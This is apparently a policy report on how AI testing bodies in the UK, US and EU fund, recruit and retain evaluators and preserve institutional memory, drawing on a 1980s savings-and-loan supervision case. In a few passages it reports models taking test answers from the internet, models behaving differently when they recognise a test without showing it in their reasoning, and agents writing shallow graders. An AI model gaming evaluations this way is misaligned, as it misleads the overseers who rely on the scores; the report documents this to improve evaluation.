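Suppose an AI body costs 50 million a year and a levy on AI companies' revenue raises 60 million a year in a boom. The body saves the extra 10 million each year for three years. A slump then cuts the levy's yield by 40%, to 36 million a year.

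| Year | Levy income (millions) | Spending (millions) | Savings at end of year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, year 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Boom, year 2 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Boom, year 3 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Slump, year 1 | 36 | 50 | 16 |
| Slump, year 2 | 36 | 50 | 2 |
| Slump, year 3 | 36 | 50 | 12 short |

The body falls 14 million a year short in the slump, so its savings of 30 million last just over two years. Without savings, it would have to cut spending by 28% at once or persuade the government to raise the levy rate by about 39%.

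How long the savings last depends heavily on how far the levy's yield falls. A 20% drop would leave a gap of 2 million a year, which the savings could cover for 15 years, but if the yield halved they would last 18 months. Revenue is probably a safer basis for a levy than profit or investment, because customers may keep paying for AI after investors have stopped funding new data centres.

Rules like those already in force elsewhere could also prevent the body from saving this much. If its savings were capped at the same share of its budget as the SEC's, it could have saved only about 2.3 million, enough to cover the gap for two months. Under the EU's rules for platforms, it would have had to use each surplus to reduce later fees.

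The savings in this example are only enough to keep existing staff. If the body took advantage of the slump to expand by a fifth, it would spend 60 million a year and run out of savings after 15 months. If recruits needed two years to become fully productive, as they did at the SEC, the money would be gone before then. Paying for the larger staff through a three-year slump would take 72 million in savings, which would require more than seven boom years of saving 10 million a year.

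## What oversight loses when experienced staff leave, and how knowledge can be kept

Steady funding lets an oversight body replace people who leave, but the replacements lack their predecessors' knowledge. In 1983 a US supervisor of savings institutions lost nearly all its field staff within months. The institutions it oversaw then made riskier loans, and more of them later failed. AI evaluators can write down much of what they know, such as test settings and the faults of particular tests. The ability to judge an ambiguous result is harder to pass on, and AI tools may now be taking over the junior work in which people learn it.

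### How the Little Rock office lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. The bank for the ninth district, in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states, including Texas. Texas had wanted the headquarters since the 1950s, and in 1983 the system's national board told the bank to move to Dallas "as rapidly as possible".

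*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division, including its chief, resigned rather than move. Most of the other eleven were clerical staff or junior assistants. The two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 savings institutions across 550,000 square miles.

The bank's president had warned before the move that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". A government staff reduction at the end of 1983 then made it harder to recruit replacements. In fiscal 1984, the share of trainees among the district's examiners was about twice that of the whole system. The number of examinations per institution fell by 28%. Examinations had normally taken several days, but most of the later ones were visits of less than a day.

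The system separated examiners from supervisors. Examiners checked whether an institution's accounts complied with the rules, but could not question the value of its loans or demand corrections. Supervisors visited the institutions, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed their boards to fix problems. The move disrupted the examiners' work, but resignations were not as heavy among them, so the district mainly lost supervisors, whose job was to exercise judgement.

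### What the savings institutions did next

Kandrac and Schlusche used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. They calculated the effect of losing the supervisors as:

(ninth district after − ninth district before) − (other districts after − other districts before)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between districts and changes that affected the whole country equally. It gives the right answer only if risky lending in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the departures, as it did in the year before the relocation. The comparison also covers only federally chartered institutions, which all followed nearly identical rules.

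The researchers measured risk as the share of a savings institution's assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could do business forbidden to the institution itself. Congress had only recently given savings institutions much more freedom to make these investments, and few of their managers had experience with them.

| Outcome | Ninth district compared with other districts |
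|---|---|
| Risky property investments as a share of assets | 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher on average, and over 7 points higher by the end of 1985 |
| Growth in total assets | 15% to 21% faster |
| Reported capital as a share of assets | 0.2 to 0.4 points higher |
| Capital without unusual accounting items | About 1 point lower |
| Cost of a failure as a share of the institution's assets | 30 to 48 points higher |

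The institutions' reported capital improved only because they relied more on items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Net worth across the industry averaged about 3.5% of assets by the mid-1980s, so even modest losses on the extra loans could make an institution insolvent. Insolvent institutions in the district also stayed open longer. Institutions that failed there were about three times as likely as failed institutions elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier.

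The estimated increase in risky investments changed between versions of the study. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), an earlier draft, put it at "as much as 5 percentage points", while the 2018 draft put it at about 7. The difference is probably mostly because the first figure is an average and the second a peak. *When All The Examiners Left* (Bank Director, 2020) quotes the 7-point figure from a later text, and that figure is the better one to use for the peak effect. The journal article, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusions about riskier lending, faster growth and costlier failures.

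Kandrac and Schlusche also estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the lending result because it is indirect. They used institutions outside the district to estimate how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure, then applied the result to the extra risk inside the district. The probability of failure rose by about 5 percentage points, from a base of 26%. The total of 24 seems to cover all of the nearly 500 institutions, although the lending estimates come from the roughly 170 that were federally chartered.

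In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week campaign. Enforcement actions rose by 76% over the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The district's extra risk-taking then stopped growing, even though the borrowed staff did not already know the institutions they examined. This suggests that experienced people can make up for some lost local knowledge. But the visitors arrived more than two years late, after the risky loans had been made. The gap between the districts narrowed in later years, perhaps because the newly hired supervisors were getting to know the institutions.

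### Oil prices and other possible causes

Oil was important to parts of the ninth district, and its price was falling in the mid-1980s. To check whether falling oil prices explained the lending, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Oil averaged less than 2% of Arkansas's economy, and its share in Missouri was similarly low. Arkansas institutions still took on more risk after the move. A comparison with institutions in five leading oil-producing states also gave no sign that oil was responsible. The result was almost the same without the notorious Texas lenders.

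Institutions in the district increased their risks by about the same amount whatever their capital. If a hidden financial shock had hit the district, we would expect those with the least capital to have increased their risks most, because weak institutions have little left to lose and sometimes gamble.

The researchers ran a placebo test on commercial banks, which worked in the same local economies as the savings institutions but had different supervisors. They matched each savings institution with the two most similar commercial banks in the same district, based on size, home lending, deposits, capital and whether they were in a metropolitan area. A regional property boom should have affected these banks too, but their risky lending showed no significant change, and the estimates were close to zero. The cause is therefore unlikely to be the local economy.

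### What the case cannot show

The ninth district lost staff and expertise at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. It is also weak evidence about ordinary turnover. A boom tends to take some of a regulator's staff each year, as it did at the SEC, and those who remain can teach the new staff. In Dallas almost nobody was left to teach them. The departures were also caused by a relocation, so the people who left were not necessarily those with the best outside offers.

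Savings institutions also had unusually strong reasons to take risks, because they had thin capital, insured deposits, new freedom to lend and a regulator whose rules were already weak. This may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche draw the opposite conclusion. They argue, in a passage quoted by Bank Director, that if supervision mattered even at what many people considered the most ineffectual supervisor in the country, modern supervisors should matter too. Other research supports their general point, though not the size of their estimates. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, reviewed the literature and concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy.

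The EU AI Office is the closest match among AI bodies because it has legal powers over companies. If it lost most of its technical staff, companies might expect fewer difficult questions and take more risks. AISI and CAISI have no such powers, so a similar loss there would mainly leave governments knowing less about the models. Companies could also become less careful if they no longer expected outside testers to find their mistakes, but the evidence from the savings institutions doesn't show how strong that effect would be.

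### What an AI testing body has to remember

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still do and explain after the people who learned it have left. For AI testing and regulation, we can divide it into five parts.

| Part | What staff can write down | What is hard to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and their known faults | Code, settings, bugs and abandoned versions | A sense of where a new test is likely to break |
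| Records of past models | Full transcripts, model versions, scores and grading decisions | Doubts that nobody noted at the time |
| Working relations with companies | Agreements, contacts and promises | Trust between particular people |
| Legal precedent | Decisions, their reasoning and court rulings | How a company is likely to react to a request |
| Judgement about ambiguous results | Checklists and past examples | How much weight to give each possible explanation |

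Known faults in evaluations are among the easiest things to record. For example, NIST reports that CAISI checked transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet in three instances and an older model, o3, in one. Evaluators who know this can block internet access or check for copied answers, which can help them avoid overstating a model's hacking ability.

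The records of a past model need to include much more than its score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to keep full logs of what a model received and produced. They should also record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that the log should include what the grader saw, its scoring rules and its decision. These records become more important when a company withdraws a model, because nobody outside the company can then repeat the test.

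People often leave out details that others need to repeat a test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. When the team rebuilds a published test, they check that its results match the original within 5%. Larger differences are fairly common because researchers do not publish settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Even careful engineers cannot always reproduce a published result, so a new employee is unlikely to do better with a former colleague's private notes.

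Relations with companies depend on both the institution and its staff. The AI Security Institute says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. New staff can maintain those standards, but a company engineer may speak more openly about an unexplained result to an evaluator who has handled sensitive information well for two years. It helps if each company knows at least two people at the testing body.

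Legal precedent survives staff changes better than other kinds of knowledge because regulators have to put their decisions in writing. The EU court ruling on platform fees, for instance, records which type of legal act the Commission should have used. Regulators leave fewer records of cases they decide not to bring. If the AI Office drops an inquiry, its staff need to write down why, or their successors may repeat the work or miss a pattern.

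Judgement is the hardest kind of knowledge to keep when experienced staff leave. Suppose a model does badly on a test of biological knowledge. It may lack the knowledge, but it may also have misread the instructions, answered in the wrong format or refused to help without saying so. The company serving it may have run a degraded version. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the test, and its written reasoning may not show this. The international guidance covers all of these problems, but interpreting results is outside its scope. A new evaluator can learn the list in a day and still not know which explanation to investigate first, or when to stop.

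### Tests that still run after their authors leave

An archived test is useful only if somebody can run it. Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the *Inspect Evals* collection, explained in a 2025 funding appeal that the tests rely on other software, which keeps changing. One major update to a widely used package stopped some tests from working. Other changes can make a test behave differently without anyone noticing, which is worse because the evaluator still gets a score.

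The tests are free, but maintaining them takes steady funding. Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to increase Arcadia's capacity from 1.5 full-time posts to 3, but budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced it to 1.2. Arcadia estimated that this left it with about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer users promptly. Arcadia was appealing for funds and so had a reason to stress such problems, but staff at AISI and CAISI had also reported faults in the tests. Private donors covered the $50,000 gap, which is small compared with the cost of rebuilding these tests in several governments.

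Arcadia Impact also hired a founding member of AISI, who had worked there as a research engineer for about a year and a half, as the project's technical lead. AISI had lost an employee but could still use some of that person's knowledge through a contractor. The project has since changed maintainers. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* now names a London non-profit as its maintainer, and it accepts new code only from contributors it has approved in advance.

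The collection runs on Inspect, a free software framework that AISI released in May 2024 and now develops with the company Meridian Labs. Inspect gives evaluators a common way to set up tests, score them and keep logs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to it, and other governments use it too. A body that uses Inspect can recruit people who already know its main tool, and outsiders can still fix the software if the body's own specialists leave.

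Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. It told AISI that Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also lists drawbacks: a general tool can be harder to debug, new features depend on someone else's priorities, and moving old tests across could take weeks and introduce new bugs. A small government body should therefore make such a move while the staff who wrote its old tests are still there.

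Shared tools can also spread mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a central collection could affect everyone who uses it, and that evaluators might all overlook the same abilities. Some tests also have to stay private, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score higher than it should. Outsiders can therefore do least to preserve a government's most sensitive tests.

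AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, describes the systems that support its tests in five parts: the testing framework, safe isolation of untrusted code, connections to AI companies' models, the computers researchers work on, and the hosting of very large open-weight models. AISI says teams rarely document this work and each develops it from scratch. The playbook should help a new engineer understand why the system was built the way it was. But AISI has not reported whether it shortens training, and instructions for running a test safely do not explain how to interpret a surprising result.

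### Pairs, overlaps and handovers

A unit can protect knowledge by making sure that at least two people know each test. Suppose a unit of 36 people has 36 tests, and 14% of its staff leave each year, the higher rate estimated earlier for bank regulators. If each test has one expert, about five tests will lose theirs in a year. If each has two experts who leave independently, fewer than one test a year, on average, will lose both. Colleagues often leave together, for example when a company hires a whole team or a new government cuts the budget, so the protection is weaker in practice and would have helped very little in Little Rock.

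Inspect Evals already uses pairs for quality control. Its volunteers work in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one manager. They submit a written plan before they start coding, then check each other's work on part of the data. Abbas and colleagues say this lets the project take on more volunteers while keeping up quality. They did not study whether it preserves knowledge when people leave, but it means a second person has run each test and read its plan. Paired leads on a government testing team would bring the same benefit, though they would have somewhat less time for other work.

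Overlapping tenures let a new employee work beside the person they will replace. For a job that people hold for two years, a three-month overlap adds 12.5% to salary costs. That seems cheap if a new evaluator would otherwise spend months rediscovering old problems. The obstacles are mostly administrative. Many employers can fill a post only when it is empty, and a security clearance can take longer than a resigning employee's notice period. An oversight body can avoid these problems by staggering start dates and always having a few more people in training than it has vacancies.

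The case for overlaps and structured handovers is based on this kind of practical reasoning, not on trials, but a body could test its own handovers quite easily. Before an evaluator leaves, a colleague could rerun one of their old tests using only the written record, then write a short interpretation of the result. The body would learn much more from this than from an exit interview on the evaluator's last day. If the scores differ by more than the 5% that Inspect Evals allows, the record is probably missing something. If the scores match but the interpretations differ, the two evaluators can discuss the judgement involved while both are still there.

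### When old knowledge stops being useful

AI changes so quickly that some knowledge is hardly worth keeping. Leading models eventually do so well on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them, and knowing the test's flaws is then useful only for comparing old results. New hires may also know more about current models than an evaluator who has spent five years in government.

Suppose an evaluator learns the same amount each year, and a share *d* of their earlier knowledge becomes useless each year. After *n* years, their useful knowledge equals (1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>) / *d* years' worth of learning.

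| Years in the job | If 10% goes out of date each year | If 40% goes out of date each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

In the slower field, someone with ten years' experience knows about 2.4 times as much as someone with three, compared with only about 1.3 times as much in the faster field. But even there, an evaluator with three years' experience knows almost twice as much as someone with one. The rates are assumptions, but they suggest that an AI body should worry more about losing people in their first two or three years than about keeping them for a whole career.

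Some parts of institutional memory also go out of date faster than others. The best way to prompt a particular model may be obsolete within months. Legal precedent lasts much longer, as does the habit of checking whether a high score came from cheating. The supervisors borrowed in 1986 lacked local knowledge but had general experience of how savings institutions got into trouble. An AI body could probably replace some of its staff with evaluators from elsewhere in the same way. Graduates who know the latest models but have never investigated a suspicious result would be a much weaker substitute.

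### AI agents and the jobs where people learn

AI tools now do some of the work that a testing body might once have given to junior staff, such as reading transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each run ten times on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many transcripts had more than 10,000 words. If a third of them were exactly that long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about nine months of full-time work to read just those.

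CAISI therefore uses AI reviewers. NIST describes a tool that has three models score each transcript for signs of problems such as cheating, then combines their scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from AISI and CAISI, says that such methods work best with human oversight. The international guidance tells evaluators to compare AI reviewers' decisions with human ones on a representative sample.

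Agents can also write tests, with mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that agents produced well-reasoned plans for judging an answer's meaning, but then wrote code that only counted keywords. Someone who read only the plan would have approved a bad test. Newer agents may make this mistake less often. The researchers' system gives the agent "evaluation skills" to guide each stage of the work. Governments therefore have another reason to write down what their best evaluators know, since both new employees and AI agents can use it.

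If AI tools do more of the reading and coding, a body can test more models with the same staff, and a wave of resignations may do less immediate damage. The risk comes later, because evaluators probably learn to recognise a strange result by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and juniors who see only the transcripts a tool has flagged will not get that practice. If a body stops hiring juniors altogether, it will depend on the companies to train its future senior staff and will have to compete with those companies to hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers in occupations exposed to AI were already hiring fewer young people while keeping experienced ones. It is uncertain whether the same will happen in AI testing, because the field is growing and still needs people for new kinds of tests.

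The checks on AI reviewers could preserve some of this training. Someone has to read a sample of transcripts to find out whether the tools are right, and a junior evaluator could do it alongside a senior one. A 2% sample of those 6,390 transcripts would be about 128, which at 10,000 words each would take about 85 hours to read, or a little over two working weeks. The two evaluators could record their decisions separately, then compare them with each other and with the tool's, and the junior would learn from each disagreement.

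## How the UK, US and EU staff their AI bodies in the current boom

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office recruit from the same small pool of AI specialists, and none can match what the leading AI companies pay. AISI has done best so far, with more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. It has several times CAISI's budget, it can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, and a special arrangement lets it bypass the usual civil service competition. But most of the evidence of its success concerns recruitment, and it is much less clear how long its specialists stay. In 2026 its chief scientist and chief technology officer both gave up their full-time posts.

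### Staff, money and rules at the three bodies

The table dates the figures because some are more than a year old and all three bodies have been changing quickly.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total and technical staff | About 250, of whom 90 technical (August 2025); about 200, of whom over 100 technical (June 2026) | Enough money for about 28 specialists (fiscal 2026, at IFP's estimated cost) | Over 125 in total (autumn 2025); 36 in the unit that evaluates models (August 2026) |
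| Budget | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, plus part of a two-year, $10 million loan | €46.5 million (figure reported in autumn 2025) |
| Pay | £100,000 to £162,500 for the director (June 2026); salary plus an allowance for technical staff | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary scale in Washington (2025) | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
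| Hiring route | Open competition, with exemptions for some specialists (since 2024) | Federal posts, guest researchers and work with non-profits (December 2025) | Candidate database, multiple-choice tests and interview (2026) |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical jobs (November 2026) | Ordinary federal posts generally require US citizenship | EU citizens only (2026) |
| Contract | Fixed periods for people hired under an exemption | Federal jobs and guest arrangements (December 2025) | One year, renewable up to six in total (contract posts for 2027) |
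| Known departures | Chief scientist and chief technology officer (2026) | Two directors (2026) | At least two people to AISI (2025) |
| Leadership vacancies | New director in post by September 2026; chief research officer advertised in June | No permanent director (2026) | Head of AI safety and lead scientific adviser (autumn 2025) |

### How AISI gets around normal civil service hiring

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that its candidates expected much faster hiring. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), people in this field usually start work one week after applying.

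Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the commission exempt an appointment from competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's department argued that the institute's goal was urgent, that it had to start quickly, and that the rest of government lacked the skills. The commission responded by piloting "class approvals", in which it approves a type of job and a way of filling it, and AISI can then hire a small number of people on those terms. AISI must hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it uses the exemptions. The commission later raised AISI's allowance and offered the same approach to other organisations. It also publishes the exemptions it approves for more senior posts.

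The exemption removes only one source of delay. The AI Security Institute's careers page in November 2026, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists one or two skills tests and two to four interviews for technical applicants. Some jobs also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A researcher from California whose visa AISI sponsors may therefore have to wait years for clearance to work on its most sensitive projects.

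AISI can also pay specialists more than a typical civil servant by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. The allowance counts as ordinary pay, but AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies to base salary. If the contribution excludes the allowance, employees with the same total pay could receive different pension contributions. For example, a specialist with a £60,000 base salary and a £40,000 allowance would get about £17,400 a year towards a pension, while a manager with a £100,000 base salary would get £28,970.

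### Fewer people at AISI, and more of them technical

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, gives about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), also puts the technical staff at over 100.

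Over the past year, AISI's technical team grew by at least a tenth while the institute as a whole apparently shrank by a fifth. If so, the number of other staff fell from about 160 to under 100. Some of this apparent drop may come from how staff were counted, since the figures are rounded and one of them could include contractors or people on loan. AISI may also have moved policy staff elsewhere in the department.

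These headcounts also don't show turnover. If technical staff left at 14% a year, the higher rate estimated earlier for US bank regulators, AISI would have had to hire about 20 people to grow from 90 technical staff to 100 in ten months. At 30% a year, it would have had to hire more than 30. AISI would look the same in a job advert either way, but at 30% a new recruit would have far fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

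Several of AISI's best-known people have left. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, joined from Google DeepMind and officially started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) called it his favourite job to date but said he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He planned to start a non-profit for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and to keep advising AISI. Yarin Gal, a research director, has also left.

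Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), stepped back at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

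Staff in less senior roles have moved to similar work elsewhere. Peter Wallich, who advised the government on AI risk at AISI, is now at the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Friederike Grosse-Holz went to the EU AI Office. The engineer who joined Arcadia Impact kept working with AISI's software.

None of the leavers whose next job is publicly known went straight to an AI company. This is mildly encouraging, but they are only a handful of people, and most were prominent enough for their plans to be announced. An engineer's move from AISI to OpenAI after 18 months would probably go unannounced. People do move from public roles into the industry. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister,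 could take a lobbying job at Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a public research funder. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

AISI has also had at least three directors. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Ilott was running the department's emerging technology and AI group by June 2026, when AISI advertised for a permanent director. Henry de Zoete was director by 7 September, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him.

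In June AISI also sought a chief research officer to lead the institute jointly with the director (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). By late November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, but their shared title does not show who holds the research post. AISI expects its director to stay for at least three years, though the contract does not require it.

### CAISI's shifting mission and small budget

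The US body also recruited well at first. Petropoulos and Reddel report in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that within months it hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks. In December 2025 it was looking for engineers, scientists, cyber experts and biologists for work ranging from attacking AI agents to measuring foreign political bias in models.

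CAISI's new mission could change who wants to work there. Someone who joined to write safety standards might not want to compare American and Chinese models, while a former intelligence analyst might be more interested in the job than before. More powerful offices also worked in CAISI's field in 2026, including the White House's task force on AI cyberattacks. If evaluators accept lower pay because they want to influence decisions, CAISI is less attractive to them when others make those decisions.

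CAISI's direct funding has not grown with its tasks. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The largest proposal for its funding is five times the smallest.

| Source of the figure | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
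| The same, plus half of the two-year loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363, a bill to write CAISI into law | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI | $26 million |
| The President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| Estimate by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | Close to $100 million |

The estimates differ partly because they describe different organisations. IFP's limited version would run basic tests of new models for the most serious risks but have little time for companies or other governments. The full version would do all the work of preparing the government for advanced AI. Obernolte proposed raising his bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

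IFP's figures are the easiest to check because IFP shows how it calculated them. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person. It uses this cost for all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates it for senior researchers. It also sets computing at 8% of staff costs and overheads, or roughly $5.7 million in the full version, which could be too low if tests of AI agents keep getting longer. The $84 million total is close to AISI's average budget of £60 million a year (about $80 million), but the match is only weak confirmation because IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks.

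CAISI's appropriation would pay for about 28 people at $350,000 each, with nothing left for outside contracts or large computing bills. The loan from a government technology fund covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department replaces it, CAISI will have about a third less to spend in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026.

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wants it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", periods in government between other jobs. Most of them would leave, but the approach could work if there were always people to replace them. If each person stayed for two years, a team of 28 would need 14 recruits a year, and a one-year hiring freeze would cut the team in half.

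### Slow hiring at the EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies but has struggled to recruit people to use them. More than 100 days after it began work in 2024, it had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. Petropoulos and Reddel contrasted this with AISI, which in under three months had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

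Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, though the Commission may have filled either since then. Applications for the scientific adviser's job had closed the previous December. The office had over 125 staff by that autumn and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. It had attracted good people, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford, and Simon Möller from Google. But Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff.

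Transformer reported several reasons for the slow progress. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply to the AI Office, while AISI could hire both EU citizens and others, such as Canadians. The Commission was also under informal pressure to balance its staff across 27 nationalities. Europe's AI specialists often move to the United States for higher pay, and many of those who stay prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels.

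As enforcement began, the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The model evaluation unit was reported to have 36 people at the same time, so the two figures may describe roughly the same team. If so, adding them together would overstate the office's growth.

The European Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in its AI Office during 2027, for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Under the procedure in its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), candidates had to register in a central database and send a separate form by 8 September 2026. They also need to know two EU languages. When a post comes up, the office searches the forms for suitable candidates and may invite them to a multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee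 an offer.

Someone who applied in September 2026 could therefore start work four months to more than a year later. A company could have hired and trained them by then. But the office will have a list of interested people when a vacancy appears, so it won't have to advertise each job from scratch.

### The pay gap with AI companies

AI companies do not publish what individual researchers earn, so estimates of the gap between company and government pay are rough. Transformer reports that technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in a few cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Petropoulos and Reddel more cautiously estimate that someone suited to be a scientific adviser would likely earn six or seven figures at a company.

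A $1 million pay package is about eight times the highest salary in the AI Office's adverts, five times the ordinary federal maximum, and more than four times the most AISI offers its director (at about $1.34 to the pound). These ratios apply to people the top companies badly want. For a lawyer, an operations manager or a recent graduate, the gap would be much smaller, and public pay might even be competitive.

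Low taxes make the AI Office's pay better than it looks. If an EU official keeps 85% of a $120,000 salary, someone who keeps 60% would have to earn $170,000 to take home the same amount. These tax rates are illustrative, but even a generous adjustment for tax closes only a small part of the gap with a seven-figure offer.

A slump would narrow the pay gap but not close it. If a $1 million company package has $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares, and the shares lose 60% of their value, the package is still worth $580,000, about three times the ordinary federal maximum. A government that can't recruit a researcher when a company pays five times as much would probably still struggle when the company pays three times as much, unless the company also stopped hiring.

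### Whether mission, access and speed make up for lower pay

People who run or study these bodies often argue that evaluators accept lower pay because the work matters, they see new models before release, and a government can hire quickly if it tries. AISI's record supports part of this argument, since its senior recruits from DeepMind and OpenAI must have given up a lot of money.

Irving's account is useful partly because he changed his mind. He had believed that safety research fitted better inside AI companies, which have the largest models and the deepest access to them. After two years at AISI he thought this was wrong and that companies pursue a fairly narrow range of safety strategies. But he was leaving to do independent research at a non-profit, so researchers who want more freedom than companies offer do not have to work in government. He was also recruiting his successor, which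 gave him a reason to stress the job's attractions.

Pay does not appear to be the main cause of the differences between the three bodies. CAISI's ordinary maximum salary is well above the AI Office's top advertised salary, yet CAISI has lost staff and two directors. The AI Office has a clear mission and can compel companies to cooperate, but it recruited slowly. AISI differs from both in several ways, including its funding, hiring rules and steadier political support, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

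The case for hiring quickly is easier to quantify. The next table uses an assumed weekly chance of a strong candidate accepting another job of 10% in a boom and 2% in a slump.

| Length of the hiring process | Still available in a boom | Still available in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 90% | 98% |
| 3 months | 25% | 77% |
| 6 months | 6% | 59% |

A three-month hiring process loses three-quarters of such candidates in a boom but only about a quarter in a slump. Slow hiring probably also lowers the quality of those who remain, since the people with the most offers drop out first. On these assumptions, AISI's exemption helps it more now than it would in a downturn. The AI Office would gain more than AISI from a downturn, even without changing any of its rules.

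None of this shows that people stay. Neither the Civil Service Commission's account nor AISI's recruitment pages report how many specialists leave each year or how long they stay on average. Testing the claim about mission would require those figures for technical staff, along with their reasons for leaving and their next employers. Many people left the SEC over pay although staff generally liked the job, and AISI's staff could likewise love the work and still leave after two years.

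### What a downturn or a loss of political interest would expose

Political interest in AI oversight was very high in Britain at the end of 2026. On 29 November, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. According to Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. He also proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. That would create more jobs for evaluators, and the AI Security Institute might have to compete with the checking organisations for staff.
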